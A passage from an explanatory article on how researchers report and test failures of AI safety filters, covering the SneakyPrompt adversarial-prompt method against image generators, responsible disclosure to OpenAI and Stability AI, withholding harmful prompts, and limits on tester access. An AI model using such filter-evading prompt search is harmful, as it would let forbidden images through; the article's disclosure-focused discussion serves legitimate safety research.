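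Three of the six suggestions from Villa's group would have providers hide timing, rewritten prompts or technical details. This secrecy is compatible with outside testing if providers tell testers more than they tell customers. A provider could keep its thresholds private and its refusals uninformative, while giving selected researchers enough access to measure failures and publish the rates. Those researchers would have to be independent enough to publish bad results.

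### Reporting failures and getting access to test

Yang and colleagues reported SneakyPrompt to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, and received no reply. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, discussed it with them in a video call and wanted to work with them on stronger filters. When Villa's group reported a leak in ChatGPT's website to OpenAI in 2024, OpenAI acknowledged the report within three days.

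Two reports are too few to show that OpenAI had improved, and they concerned different problems. One was about a website that sends out hidden text, which is an ordinary software bug that a company can confirm and fix. The other was about a method that finds new adversarial prompts, which has no single fix and may not fit a reporting process designed for bugs.

Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Yang's group released its code but put the explicit pictures and some of the prompts behind a password. Villa's group sent OpenAI the paper before publication and removed harmful prompts from the public data, though other researchers can request an encrypted copy. The public files also contain a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text that identifies the prompt without showing it. A provider could hash incoming prompts and block exact matches, which would help stop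 reuse without spreading the prompts.

Access limits which services researchers test. Reviewers of the SneakyPrompt paper noted that DALL·E 2's was the only commercial filter it tested. Yang and colleagues replied that many other services lacked a well-documented programming interface or charged too much. Account penalties also hinder testers, who send the same forbidden requests as attackers and can lose their accounts for it. Providers could exempt approved testers, but they would then be choosing who examines them.

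Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, so an outside researcher can't safely test whether a service would produce them, even to report the failure. Harmless stand-ins such as Yang's cat-and-dog filter avoid this problem, but they can't show how well a provider's own filter handles the images that matter most.
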